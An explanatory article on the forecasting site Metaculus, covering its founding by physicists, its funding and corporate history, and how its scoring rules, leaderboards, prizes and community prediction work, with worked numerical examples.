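# Metaculus: a forecasting site founded by physicists and its estimates of when general AI will arrive

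## Why two physicists started a forecasting site

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events, such as a rocket launching by a certain date. Anyone can sign up and answer questions, and the site scores everyone who answered once the outcome is clear. It also publishes a forecast that combines the individual answers. Its best-known questions ask when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and people who argue about AI often quote the resulting dates. The site began with broader aims, and many of its first questions were not about AI.

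The idea came from Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on the early universe, black holes and the foundations of quantum mechanics. According to his biography on the website of Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre, he had already started the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which has supported research in fundamental physics since 2006, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has worked since 2014 on the dangers and benefits of powerful technologies, particularly AI. His co-founder Greg Laughlin, an astronomer who looks for planets around other stars, was a colleague at Santa Cruz who had moved to Yale by September 2016. The third founder, Max Wainwright, was a former postdoc who had become a data scientist.

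Metaculus started in 2014 according to Aguirre's biography, but in 2016 according to Sylvain Chevalier, who works there. The site was already online by 30 December 2015, when PAH (2015) told an association of amateur astronomers about it in *Scientific prediction markets* and linked to questions numbered as high as 38. One was about new planets in the solar system, and another was about KIC 8462852, a star whose dimming astronomers had trouble explaining.

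### Two motives

Aguirre gave his reasons in February 2016, in an email interview with Bee, the physicist who writes the blog Backreaction. The first was that FLI, which hopes to steer new technologies, needed some idea of how AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were likely to develop. It could have hired a team of researchers to work that out, but Aguirre preferred to build a platform that would collect predictions from anyone willing to make them, track who did well, and combine the results. He told the interviewer Daniel Filan much the same in 2025, though by then he thought the forecasts themselves had been of little use to FLI.

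The second motive came from FQXi, which likes to fund physics that national agencies consider too risky. It therefore has to judge how risky a proposal is and how much would follow if it worked. Aguirre's example was his own research. Some theories of the early universe imply that our universe is one bubble among many, and that a collision with another bubble might have left a visible trace. Finding such a trace would be a major discovery. But the general theory might be wrong, only some versions of it contain bubbles, and only some of those would produce collisions that anyone could observe. He thought the search deserved a few years of a graduate student's or postdoc's time, but not a dedicated satellite. He and Laughlin hoped a crowd could routinely make such judgements, whether the question was which of forty unread papers to open first or whether to spend $2 million on an experiment.

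Aguirre was also irritated by the way experts talk about unlikely disasters. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, the post that introduced the site, Aguirre (2016) imagined a worried scientist asking an expert whether the probability of a runaway greenhouse effect is 0.0001%, 1% or 10%. The expert only repeats that it isn't very likely. That answer doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on prevention, since the highest of the three figures is 100,000 times the lowest. In *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Aguirre suggested to Ronson that if AI were a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, it should get about a tenth as much money. This rule is crude because it ignores what a dollar buys in each field, but applying it still requires a numerical estimate of the risks.

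Aguirre proposed estimating the probability of rare events by breaking them into steps. For example, one route to nuclear war might start in Estonia: ethnic Russians protest there within five years, NATO sends more troops, ten or more demonstrators die, and the violence turns into a military conflict. Each step is easier to think about than "nuclear war". If the steps had probabilities of, say, 20%, 50%, 10% and 5%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, the chance of a conflict by this route would be their product, 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Repeating this for many routes would produce what Aguirre called a "probability map" of possible futures. He expected the map to have large errors and blank areas but thought it much better than having none.

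### The site in 2016

The first version of Metaculus was much simpler. Every question was binary (yes or no), and each user entered one probability between 1% and 99%. Topics included self-driving cars, Go-playing programs, nuclear fusion, and the detection of gravitational waves and of a ninth planet. When a question resolved, meaning that someone judged whether its written conditions had come true, users gained or lost points based on their own forecast, the crowd's forecast and the outcome. The crowd's forecast was a plain median, the middle value of all the forecasts.

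The range of 1% to 99% fit poorly with Aguirre's motive for starting the site. He told Ronson that there is a huge difference between a 0.01% and a 2% yearly chance of nuclear war, but users of the 2016 site could not enter the first number. They could get such small probabilities only by multiplying the answers to several easier questions, and the site did not yet link questions to one another. Aguirre planned to build contingent questions and Bayes nets (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others).

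About 1,300 people had registered by the summer of 2016, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*. Their first well-known miss came that June, when they put the chance that the United Kingdom would vote to leave the European Union at 32% and it voted to leave. Aguirre replied that the aim was to get a probability, not a yes or a no. He was right as far as it goes, since things with a 32% chance happen about one time in three. But the same reply could be used to excuse any forecast other than 0% or 100%, so it needs some further test to back it up.

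### What makes a prediction good

Aguirre described such a test on a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*. He named four qualities of a good prediction.

A forecasting question should be specific enough that everyone later agrees on whether the thing has happened. He warned that this is surprisingly hard, because cases tend to come up that nobody thought of when writing the question.

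A forecast should give a probability, because "I think it's going to rain tomorrow" could mean 51% to one listener and 90% to another. For a quantity, such as a date or a temperature, it should give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all possible values.

A prediction should be precise, by which Aguirre meant a probability close to 0% or 100%, or a narrow distribution. He called this "resolution" in his 2016 post, though statisticians usually call it sharpness. Someone who answers 50% to every question is never badly wrong but gives others little information.

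Forecasts should also be calibrated. About 90% of the events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance should happen, and about half of those given a 50% chance. People who felt certain of winning the $1.5 billion Powerball lottery in January 2016 made precise but terribly calibrated forecasts.

The last two can conflict. Take a town where it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster says 90% on some mornings and 5% on others, and it rains at those rates. Saying 50% to everything, which Aguirre called an easy way to be calibrated, works only if half the events happen. A safer number is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind usually occur.

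Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former stock trader who was the other guest, added that calibration is a property of a forecaster, or any other source of forecasts, rather than of a single forecast. This applies to every number on Metaculus. To check whether a crowd that gave Brexit a 32% chance was calibrated, one has to collect all its forecasts near 32% and count how many came true.

Early predictions on Metaculus were fairly well calibrated. Science News reported a review of more than 2,000 individual predictions, in which events that users thought 80% likely happened about eight times in ten. Aguirre told Ronson that only 85% or 90% of the things users called 99% certain happened, while events rated at 1% or 5% happened about as often as they should. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved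 questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened at roughly the stated rates overall, but the crowds consistently guessed too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

It also does not make a forecast easy to use. Chevalier admits that newcomers to Metaculus do not know what to do with a forecast of 75%.

### Eclipses and weather

People can predict an eclipse much better than the clouds that might hide it, but Aguirre said that to a physicist the two problems are almost the same. In both, one measures the present state of a system and applies known laws to calculate a later state. The measurements are never exact, so an honest forecaster runs the calculation many times from slightly different starting points and treats the spread of results as a probability distribution. Meteorologists call such a set of runs an ensemble.

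Simulations of an eclipse hardly differ from one another, even a thousand years ahead, because astronomers know the positions of the Earth and Moon so well. (The launch post misdated the 2017 eclipse to 14 August; it occurred on 21 August, as astronomers had predicted.) The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences at the start quickly grow into large ones. Better data and finer simulations can extend a weather forecast from hours to days, but Aguirre did not believe they would ever extend it to a month.

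He and Critch agreed that complicated systems can still be partly predictable despite this. Nobody can follow one molecule of air across a room, but the air as a whole reliably fills the room. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, explains why such averages are predictable even when the individual parts are not. Climate is easier to predict than weather for a similar reason. Critch gave the example of traffic, where he could not say where any one driver was going but was confident of a jam on the way into San Francisco the next morning. The stock market is harder to predict because a share price already reflects everyone's best prediction, and anyone who finds an error in it trades until the error is gone.

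Aguirre thought parts of technology were closer to the climate end. Research funding and computing power had followed steady curves for years, and extending a curve usually works better than guessing. He expected computing power to grow by a factor of about eight in five years, or three doublings. Critch was warier of curves. He said a trend is the sum of many people's actions, and a forecaster who doesn't know what drives it can't tell when it will stop. The date of a first AGI is even harder to forecast than computing power because it is a single event, with no earlier series of such events to average.

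### Why ask a crowd

The "wisdom of crowds" is the finding that the average of many people's estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Aguirre explained it to Ronson in terms of laboratory measurements. Measurements suffer from systematic error, which pushes them all the same way, and from noise, which varies at random from one to the next and decreases with more data.

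Suppose each of N forecasters is off by a random amount with a typical size of s, and their errors are independent. The average of their forecasts is then off by about s/√N. With typical errors of 20 percentage points, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the random error to 2 points. But if the forecasters also all lean 10 points too high, perhaps because they read the same things, the average will be 10 points too high as well, and adding another thousand similar people won't change that. A median behaves in much the same way, except that a few extreme forecasts affect it less.

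Aguirre had a remedy for systematic overconfidence. If events that users rate at 99% happen only 85% or 90% of the time, the site can lower such forecasts before publishing them. Individuals couldn't do this reliably because their own records are too small. The site can also give more weight to users who have done well before. Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute that both adjustments beat the plain median, which itself beat almost every individual. Both require many resolved questions, and they help on a new question only if people make the same kind of error on it as they did on the old ones.

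One good reason to doubt the crowd's forecast is that its members may not forecast independently. In the comments under his post *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (Alexander, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that he had to cover part of the screen with his hand to avoid seeing the crowd's number before he had settled on his own. A user who sees that number first and then adjusts it a little adds less new information than an independent forecaster would. Another commenter replied that Metaculus had hidden the crowd's forecast on a few questions but had not properly studied the effect.

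The other doubt came from Critch, who thought that a crowd has little wisdom to pool on a question it hasn't thought about. I find this hard to dismiss on questions such as human extinction, which almost nobody has a job thinking about for even an hour. He would rather ask a small group who had shown that they had put in the time. Aguirre partly agreed. In his experience of running the site, experts were often terrible at forecasting their own subject, so he wanted people with both knowledge and forecasting practice. He knows a lot about black holes, for example, but he said that someone who knew nothing about them and had counted how citations accumulate would beat him at guessing how often other physicists will cite a given paper on the subject.

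### What the founders borrowed

Metaculus took its vocabulary, and probably its general character, from physics. The evidence that such a site could work came from outside physics, and Aguirre credits it in his launch post.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year on world politics. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited several thousand volunteers, gave them basic training and combined their forecasts with an algorithm. It won the first two seasons and was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other research teams. Aguirre learned from the project that some people are persistently better at prediction than others and can improve with training, and that combining many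 forecasts can give well-calibrated probabilities even on messy political questions. By September 2016 a "handful" of Metaculus users had better average scores than the crowd on the same questions, as Aguirre told Futurism's *Forecasting the Future*, though the crowd did better than nearly everyone else.

A second IARPA project, SciCast, was closer in subject. It opened at George Mason University in January 2014 with questions on science and technology, and it used a method that the economist Robin Hanson, who also trained in physics, had developed. SciCast was a prediction market played for points. Forecasters spent points to move the group's probability up or down, and larger moves took more points. Those who moved it the right way earned points, which gave them more influence. Users could also link questions. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology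 Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of a cherry harvest linked to the number of honeybees, where a worse forecast for bees automatically lowered the forecast for cherries. In a two-year test on geopolitical questions, the method did 40% better than a simple average.

In 2016 Metaculus was cruder than SciCast, an older site, because it combined forecasts by taking their median and did not link related questions. But SciCast had lost its main IARPA funding in 2015 and gone into hibernation. Metaculus did not depend on a government contract, and it was easier to use because people only had to type in what they believed.

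### Points instead of money

Metaculus has never been a real-money prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Bee gave one reason when introducing the interview with Aguirre. A cash reward would have to be as large as several years of research grants to make scientists judge ideas honestly, including their rivals' ideas, and most scientists care more about their reputation anyway. A public record of good and bad forecasts directly affects a forecaster's reputation. Aguirre hoped that people would one day earn the right to make pronouncements about the future through a record of accurate predictions.

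The other consideration was American law. Posting as aaguirre on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, he named the rules on online gambling and on unregulated securities trading as the main obstacles to prediction markets in the United States. He also pointed out that Metaculus users don't have to lock up money until a distant event happens, as traders in a prediction market do.

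The drawback is that a careless forecaster loses only points. Metaculus has since added prizes, so forecasters can now win money, but they still can't lose any. Its autumn tournament offers $5,000, plus $2,500 if the crowd beats a guest forecaster, the Spanish journalist Kiko Llaneras (Metaculus, 2026).

### From side project to company

The site stayed small for its first few years. The pandemic gave it a practical subject, and in February 2020 it began offering prizes for questions, forecasts and analyses about the new coronavirus. Gaia Dempsey, who had driven the pandemic work, then became chief executive, and Aguirre stayed on as president of the board, as he wrote in a Metaculus staffing notice.

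Metaculus's money came mostly from philanthropy. A fund within the effective altruism movement gave about $300,000 in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to the same movement, awarded $5.5 million in July 2022 and added $2.75 million in April 2024 for work on the platform, according to its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024). The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $20,000 three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy and its circle have long treated AI as a major risk, and aaguirre acknowledged a "heavy overlap" between Metaculus users and effective altruists. None of this shows that anyone has tried to influence a forecast, but the funders and many of the forecasters come from the same intellectual community, so the forecasters might share errors that averaging cannot remove.

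In September 2022 the firm became a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. Metaculus (2022) listed three: developing the communities that make and study forecasts, informing the decisions of organisations that serve the public, and giving the public more access to forecasts. In the same announcement, Metaculus reported its millionth prediction, across more than 6,000 questions, and a new AI team. AI was now one of its four main subjects, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. The company had about 25 employees in 2023.

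Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024. He came from the AI Objectives Institute, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he had developed software to help under-resourced communities talk to government officials. Under him, the company rewrote the site from scratch and released the code for anyone to use. Its audience grew quickly. Metaculus (2025) reported over 17,000 registrations from more than 100 countries for a single contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, about thirteen times the site's membership in 2016.

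Many of the newer participants are bots. Aguirre built the site on the premise that humans were, as he put it in 2017, by far the best prediction machines in existence, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. In the summer 2026 season of Metaculus's own contest between humans and bots, ten professional forecasters faced 274 bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck.

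## How forecasts are scored and combined

To answer a binary question on Metaculus, a user drags a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, and can change it at any time until the question closes. That probability is used to calculate both the published forecast and the user's own score. Although scoring comes last, it affects the individual forecasts and therefore the published one, because users who want a good score will choose whatever probability the scoring rule rewards.

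### Why honesty pays

The simplest rule would give each forecaster a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Someone who said 80% would get 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show the flaw in this rule.

Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six, and the forecaster knows the chance is one in six, or about 17%. An honest answer of 17% scores 0.83 on five of the six rolls and 0.17 on the other, for an average of 0.72. An answer of 5% averages 0.80. The best answer under this rule is 0%, so a forecaster who understood it would claim that a six was impossible.

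Metaculus uses the log score instead, which is the natural logarithm of the same probability:

log score = ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened

A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative number, so scores closer to zero are better. The honest answer to the die question now earns a better score on average.

| Forecast for a six | Average under the simple rule | Average log score |
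|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

Whatever probability a forecaster believes, reporting it gives them the highest expected log score. If they believe the probability is q but type p, their expected score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Raising p increases the first term at a rate of q/p and decreases the second at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − p). These rates are equal only when p = q, so the expected score peaks there. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

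The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), is also proper. Metaculus preferred the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. In the second case, the same move worsens the Brier score by only 0.018. The log score therefore suits a site whose founder wanted to distinguish between very small risks, although the slider stops at 0.1%.

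### Beating chance and beating other people

Log scores on binary questions are never positive, which many users found confusing, so since November 2023 Metaculus has converted them into two other scores.

The baseline score compares a forecast with 50%, the answer of someone who knows nothing about the question:

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 80% scores 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.8) = +68 if the answer is yes and 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.2) = −132 if it is no. Someone who really believes 80% should expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28. The same person would do worse, on average, by typing anything else:

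| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +15 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

The limits on the slider keep the score between −897 and +99.9. By November 2023 the average baseline score on binary questions was +13. That is about what someone would average by saying 71% every time and being right 71% of the time. (On a question with several possible answers, Metaculus compares the forecast with an equal chance for each.)

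A baseline score depends heavily on how hard the question is. Anyone can get +90 or so on whether the sun will rise. The peer score corrects for this by comparing each forecaster with the others on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln pᵢ)

Here the pᵢ are the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the answer is yes. Alex gets +84, Bailey +41 and Cedar −124. Apart from rounding, these add up to zero, as the scores on every question do, because any points a forecaster gains from being compared with another are subtracted from the other's score.

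Metaculus adds up baseline scores for one leaderboard and averages peer scores for another. The sum favours people who answer a lot of questions, and the average is meant for people who answer fewer and think harder about them. When Metaculus first ranked users by average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. In the end it gave everyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each scoring zero, to bring them up to 40.

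### Dates and quantities

Questions such as "When will people land on Mars?" need a whole probability distribution. The user builds a curve from up to five humps and sets the position, width and weight of each. Any exact moment has essentially no chance of being the right one, so Metaculus scores the height of the curve at the actual answer, which is the probability density there:

baseline score = 100 × (ln(height at the answer) − ln(height of a flat curve)) / 2

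Metaculus measures heights so that a flat curve over the whole range has a height of 1. If the question allows answers beyond one or both ends of the range, the flat curve puts 5% of the probability beyond each open end, and its height drops to 0.95 or 0.9 respectively. Metaculus chose to divide by 2 only so that scores on these questions would average about the same as scores on binary ones.

For example, on a question whose answer must fall within a particular century, a forecaster might spread 30% evenly over one decade and 70% evenly over the other nine. A flat curve would have a height of 1 throughout. The forecaster's curve has a height of 3 in the favoured decade, which scores +55 if the event happens then, and 0.78 in the other decades, which scores −13 if it happens in one of those. Metaculus adds a thin flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve so that nobody's score is infinitely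 bad, and limits the peak to a height of about 35.

With this kind of score, two people who put the same density on the year when something happens get the same score, even if one put the rest of the probability on neighbouring years and the other put it half a century away. Statisticians call such a score local. *Scoring Rules* contrasts it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the counterpart of the Brier score for continuous questions. The CRPS uses the whole curve, so it penalises probability placed far from the answer. Both scores are proper. Metaculus asked its users which they preferred, got a split vote and kept the local score.

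If the answer falls beyond an open end of the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been a binary one about whether the answer would fall there, according to a later edition of its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster who put 20% beyond that end gets the same score as one who answered the binary question with 20%, whatever the shape of the rest of the curve.

### Scoring a forecast over time

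A question can stay open for months or years, and Metaculus wants users to update their forecasts as news comes in, so it scores a user's forecast at every moment the question is open and averages the scores. Suppose a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A user makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second, raises it to 70% on the third, leaves it there on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27.

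The drawback is that a busy person with good judgement can lose to a mediocre forecaster who checks the site every morning. Metaculus acknowledged this when it redesigned the scores. By default, it now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it. A withdrawn forecast no longer gains or loses points, and it no longer counts towards the published number. This happens after about five weeks on a one-year question and after five years on a question scheduled to last 50.

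When a question resolves early, Metaculus still averages scores over the whole period up to the scheduled close, counting the days after the resolution as zeros. Users often complain that they were right but got hardly any points.

Averaging scores over the time a question stays open can reward exaggerated forecasts when the question can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired immediately. If that doesn't happen, he has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecast that Alex will be fired this year is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. A forecaster trying to game the score would say 99% this week and 5% afterwards. If Alex is fired this week, the 99% forecast earns a high score for the question's entire life. If he isn't, that week's bad score is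 only one of 52 in the average.

Without the zeros, the cynic's expected score is +68 and the honest forecaster's is +36. With the zeros, an early firing gives the cynic only one good week out of 52, and the expected scores become +48 for the cynic and +56 for the honest forecaster.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed that Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, wrongly averaged scores over only the days before a question resolved. They gave the example of a year-long question about an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. During those two weeks, a forecast of 74% would have had the best expected score. They also found a real question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast started out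 suspiciously high. Metaculus used the correct rule, which averages over the whole scheduled period, but if an event happens one year into a 50-year question, forecasters who predicted it keep only a fiftieth of their score.

### The argument over the old points

Until late 2023 Metaculus ranked its users by points, which were also proper but much more complicated. In February 2021 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote weekly about the pandemic, joined the site because he thought its 90% chance of a quick approval for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was far too low. He then saw that he would gain points on a second question whatever happened. In *Covid 2 11 as expected* (2021) he concluded that "the points don't matter" and that he was probably done with Metaculus.

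Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked through the problem on his own blog, and Mowshowitz both accepted that forecasters did best under the rule by entering their true beliefs. They objected to how the rule affected whether people answered a question at all and how much work they put in. Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would collect more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt, a real-money prediction market, the first person would lose a lot of money.

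The free points came from a system of imaginary bets. A user's points on a question with N forecasters were:

points = a × (log score relative to 50%) + b × (average result of bets against every other forecaster)

with a = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30) and b = 30 log₂(1 + N/30). The bets mattered more on popular questions. With 30 forecasters b was half of a, and with 210 they were equal.

In each bet, the forecaster with the higher probability backed yes and the other backed no, and each got the other's odds. Metaculus describes the payoffs on a page about the old system. A person at 80% betting against someone at 20% won 0.8 if the answer was yes and lost 0.2 if it was no. The payoffs were reversed for the person at 20%, so either way the winner gained 0.8, the loser lost 0.2, and the site made up the difference of 0.6.

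Suppose half the crowd forecasts 10%, half forecasts 90%, and a newcomer who knows nothing forecasts 50%. The newcomer wins 0.9 from each person in the half that turns out to be wrong and loses 0.1 to each person in the other half, for an average of +0.4 however the question resolves. The log part of the score is zero at 50%, so the newcomer's total score is certain to be positive.

Aguirre (2021) answered the critics on 27 February in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*. According to Alexander's summary, Aguirre argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a rule that awards slightly more points than it deducts encourages them to make more. People still gained far more points by being right. The best way to collect points without thinking would be to copy the crowd's current forecast, which would leave it unchanged.

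This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that spammers would ruin the forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that copied forecasts can keep the crowd's number in place after the facts have changed, because people too lazy to think about a question usually don't update their forecasts either. Accepting the argument also means accepting that points were a poor measure of skill. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten users had done worse per question than the crowd. One of the two, himself among the top 50, thought that someone who only copied the crowd could reach the top 100 within a few months. Alexander was partly reassured, but still disliked the idea that his careful guesses would earn fewer points than a boring strategy he would never follow.

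Ranking people by their average score would have caused the opposite problem. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because answering would be expected to worsen their average. A site that ranked people this way would get most of its forecasts on questions whose answers are nearly certain.

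The baseline and peer scores replaced points in November 2023. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind the peer score. Metaculus had also been using a "relative score", which compared forecasters with the crowd's median, but the crowd was so hard to beat that most people had negative scores and many became discouraged. Peer scores average zero by construction.

The change addressed about half of the complaint. No forecast can have a positive baseline score for both yes and no. But the baseline leaderboard still favours people who answer many questions, which the announcement, *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, lists among the most appealing features of the old points. A peer score can also still be positive whatever happens, though the points now come out of other people's scores. For example, if half the crowd forecasts 10% and half forecasts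 90%, a newcomer who forecasts 50% gets +51 either way.

### What prizes do to forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. But someone who wants to finish in the top three may do better by exaggerating the chance of an unlikely outcome. If everyone else expects the likely outcome, a forecaster who agrees with them will finish near the middle when it happens. One who bets on a surprise will usually finish near the bottom but will sometimes win.

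Sempere and Lawsen simulated this with a tournament of five continuous questions. A perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every question, competed against 30 ordinary players. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when answering honestly, 16.2% when shifting and widening one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. The last two figures are the best results from many distortions they tried, so the true gains are probably a little smaller.

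In this simulation, most of the temptation disappeared after about ten questions, but that doesn't always hold. In another version, with 100 players and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while competitors whose forecasts were slightly off did so about 15% of the time. Their errors made their scores more variable, which gave them a better chance of scoring high enough to reach the top five.

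The authors also worried that forecasters would keep useful arguments to themselves, since posting one helps others catch up. They quote a top-ten forecaster who had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share." Eight of the top ten users commented on 16% or less of the questions they answered. In Metaculus's own tournament on AI progress, which had a $50,000 prize fund, the organisers required at least three comments from each participant in later rounds because the first round had been thin.

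Before March 2024, Metaculus divided prize money according to the exponential of each person's total relative score, multiplied by the fraction of the time that they had a forecast standing. Under that formula, one extra point multiplied a person's share by 2.7. Metaculus now adds up each person's peer scores and squares the total. Anyone with a total below zero gets nothing, and the rest split the money in proportion to their squared totals. If three people finish with totals of 300, 200 and 100, they get 64%, 29% and 7%.

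Rewards no longer drop sharply between third and fourth place, which removes most of the reason to gamble. Squaring the total score still slightly favours risk. A certain total of 200 earns 40,000 units, while an even chance of 100 or 300 earns 50,000 on average. This advantage shrinks as questions are added, because luck averages out and skill accumulates. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. It also gives less weight to questions on which forecasts are likely to be right or wrong together.

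The new formula still gives forecasters a reason to withhold information. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so helping a rival lowers a forecaster's own score. Metaculus tries to offset this by awarding medals for comments and featuring the best ones each week.

### From many forecasts to one

Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which combines each user's latest active forecast and excludes bots by default. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. For a binary question, it then takes the weighted median, which is the forecast at which half the total weight is reached when the forecasts are sorted from low to high.

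Suppose five people have answered a question.

| Order of last update | Forecast | Weight (e^√n) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 20% | 2.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 4.1 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 40% | 7.4 | 25% |
| 5 (newest) | 95% | 9.4 | 32% |

Sorted by size, the forecasts are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 95%. The first three have 43% of the total weight and the fourth brings that to 68%, so the community prediction, which is the weighted median, is 40%. The ordinary median, which ignores the forecasts' age, is 30%. The ordinary mean is 42%, and the weighted mean is 51%.

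The fifth person, who forecast 95%, might know something or might be a crank. Their forecast raised the weighted median from 30% to 40% and the weighted mean from 31% to 51%. If they had said 60%, the median would still have risen to 40%. The usual argument for a median is that it doesn't depend on how extreme an outlying forecast is.

But a median can also jump. If a sixth person also forecasts 95%, the two newest forecasts have just over half of the weight, and the community prediction jumps from 40% to 95%. The weighted mean would be 64%. With hundreds of forecasters, the forecasts usually cover almost every percentage point, so the median moves in small steps. On a question that few people have answered, a sudden move may reflect one person's opinion.

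The weights also determine how quickly the combined forecast can change. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that if N people have answered a question, about √N of them have to update before the combined forecast changes much. With 100 forecasters, the ten most recent forecasts have 43% of the weight and the twenty most recent have 69%. This keeps the combined forecast current, but it also gives a lot of influence to people who respond to the latest news.

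For dates and quantities, Metaculus takes a weighted average of all the forecasters' curves instead of a median of their probabilities. The date people quote is usually the median of this combined curve, the point with half of the probability on either side. The combined curve is often wider than any individual's because it reflects disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's own uncertainty.

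When a crowd is split, the median date can be misleading. Suppose forecasters with 51% of the weight expect an event between 2028 and 2032, and those with the other 49% expect it between 2055 and 2065, with each group's forecast spread evenly over its period. The median is late in 2031. Shifting two percentage points of weight from the first group to the second moves the median to 2055, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. It is therefore better to look at the whole curve before quoting a date from Metaculus.

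### The Metaculus Prediction

The community prediction gives equal weight to a beginner and a top forecaster if they updated at the same time. For years Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records. It then moved the result toward 0% or 100%, a step forecasters call extremising.

Extremising moves a combined forecast further from 50% to account for evidence that forecasters don't share. Suppose two people start at 50% on some question, then each finds a different, independent piece of evidence and moves to 70%. The average and median of their forecasts are both 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be at about 84%, because the second piece adds to the first. If both people had read the same article instead, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse. A site therefore has to judge from past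 questions how much its users' information overlaps.

The best-known evidence for extremising, which might turn a 70% forecast into 85%, comes from the Good Judgment Project. Sempere and Lawsen noted that the tournament the project won used the flawed averaging rule described above, under which exaggerating even an accurate forecast can improve its score. In one of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, yet the forecast that scores best during the first half is 75%. They guessed that this affected the project's results only slightly.

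The Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* recalculated the community prediction using only the 5 to 30 users with the best records, and these small groups almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its past values are available only in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts.

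### Hiding the crowd's number

The community prediction is good enough that copying it often gives a positive peer score. In the example with five forecasters, copying the community prediction of 40% would have scored +12 if the answer was yes and +36 if it was no. The peer score compares a forecast with the geometric mean of the others, and one very bad forecast lowers that mean a lot while barely moving the median.

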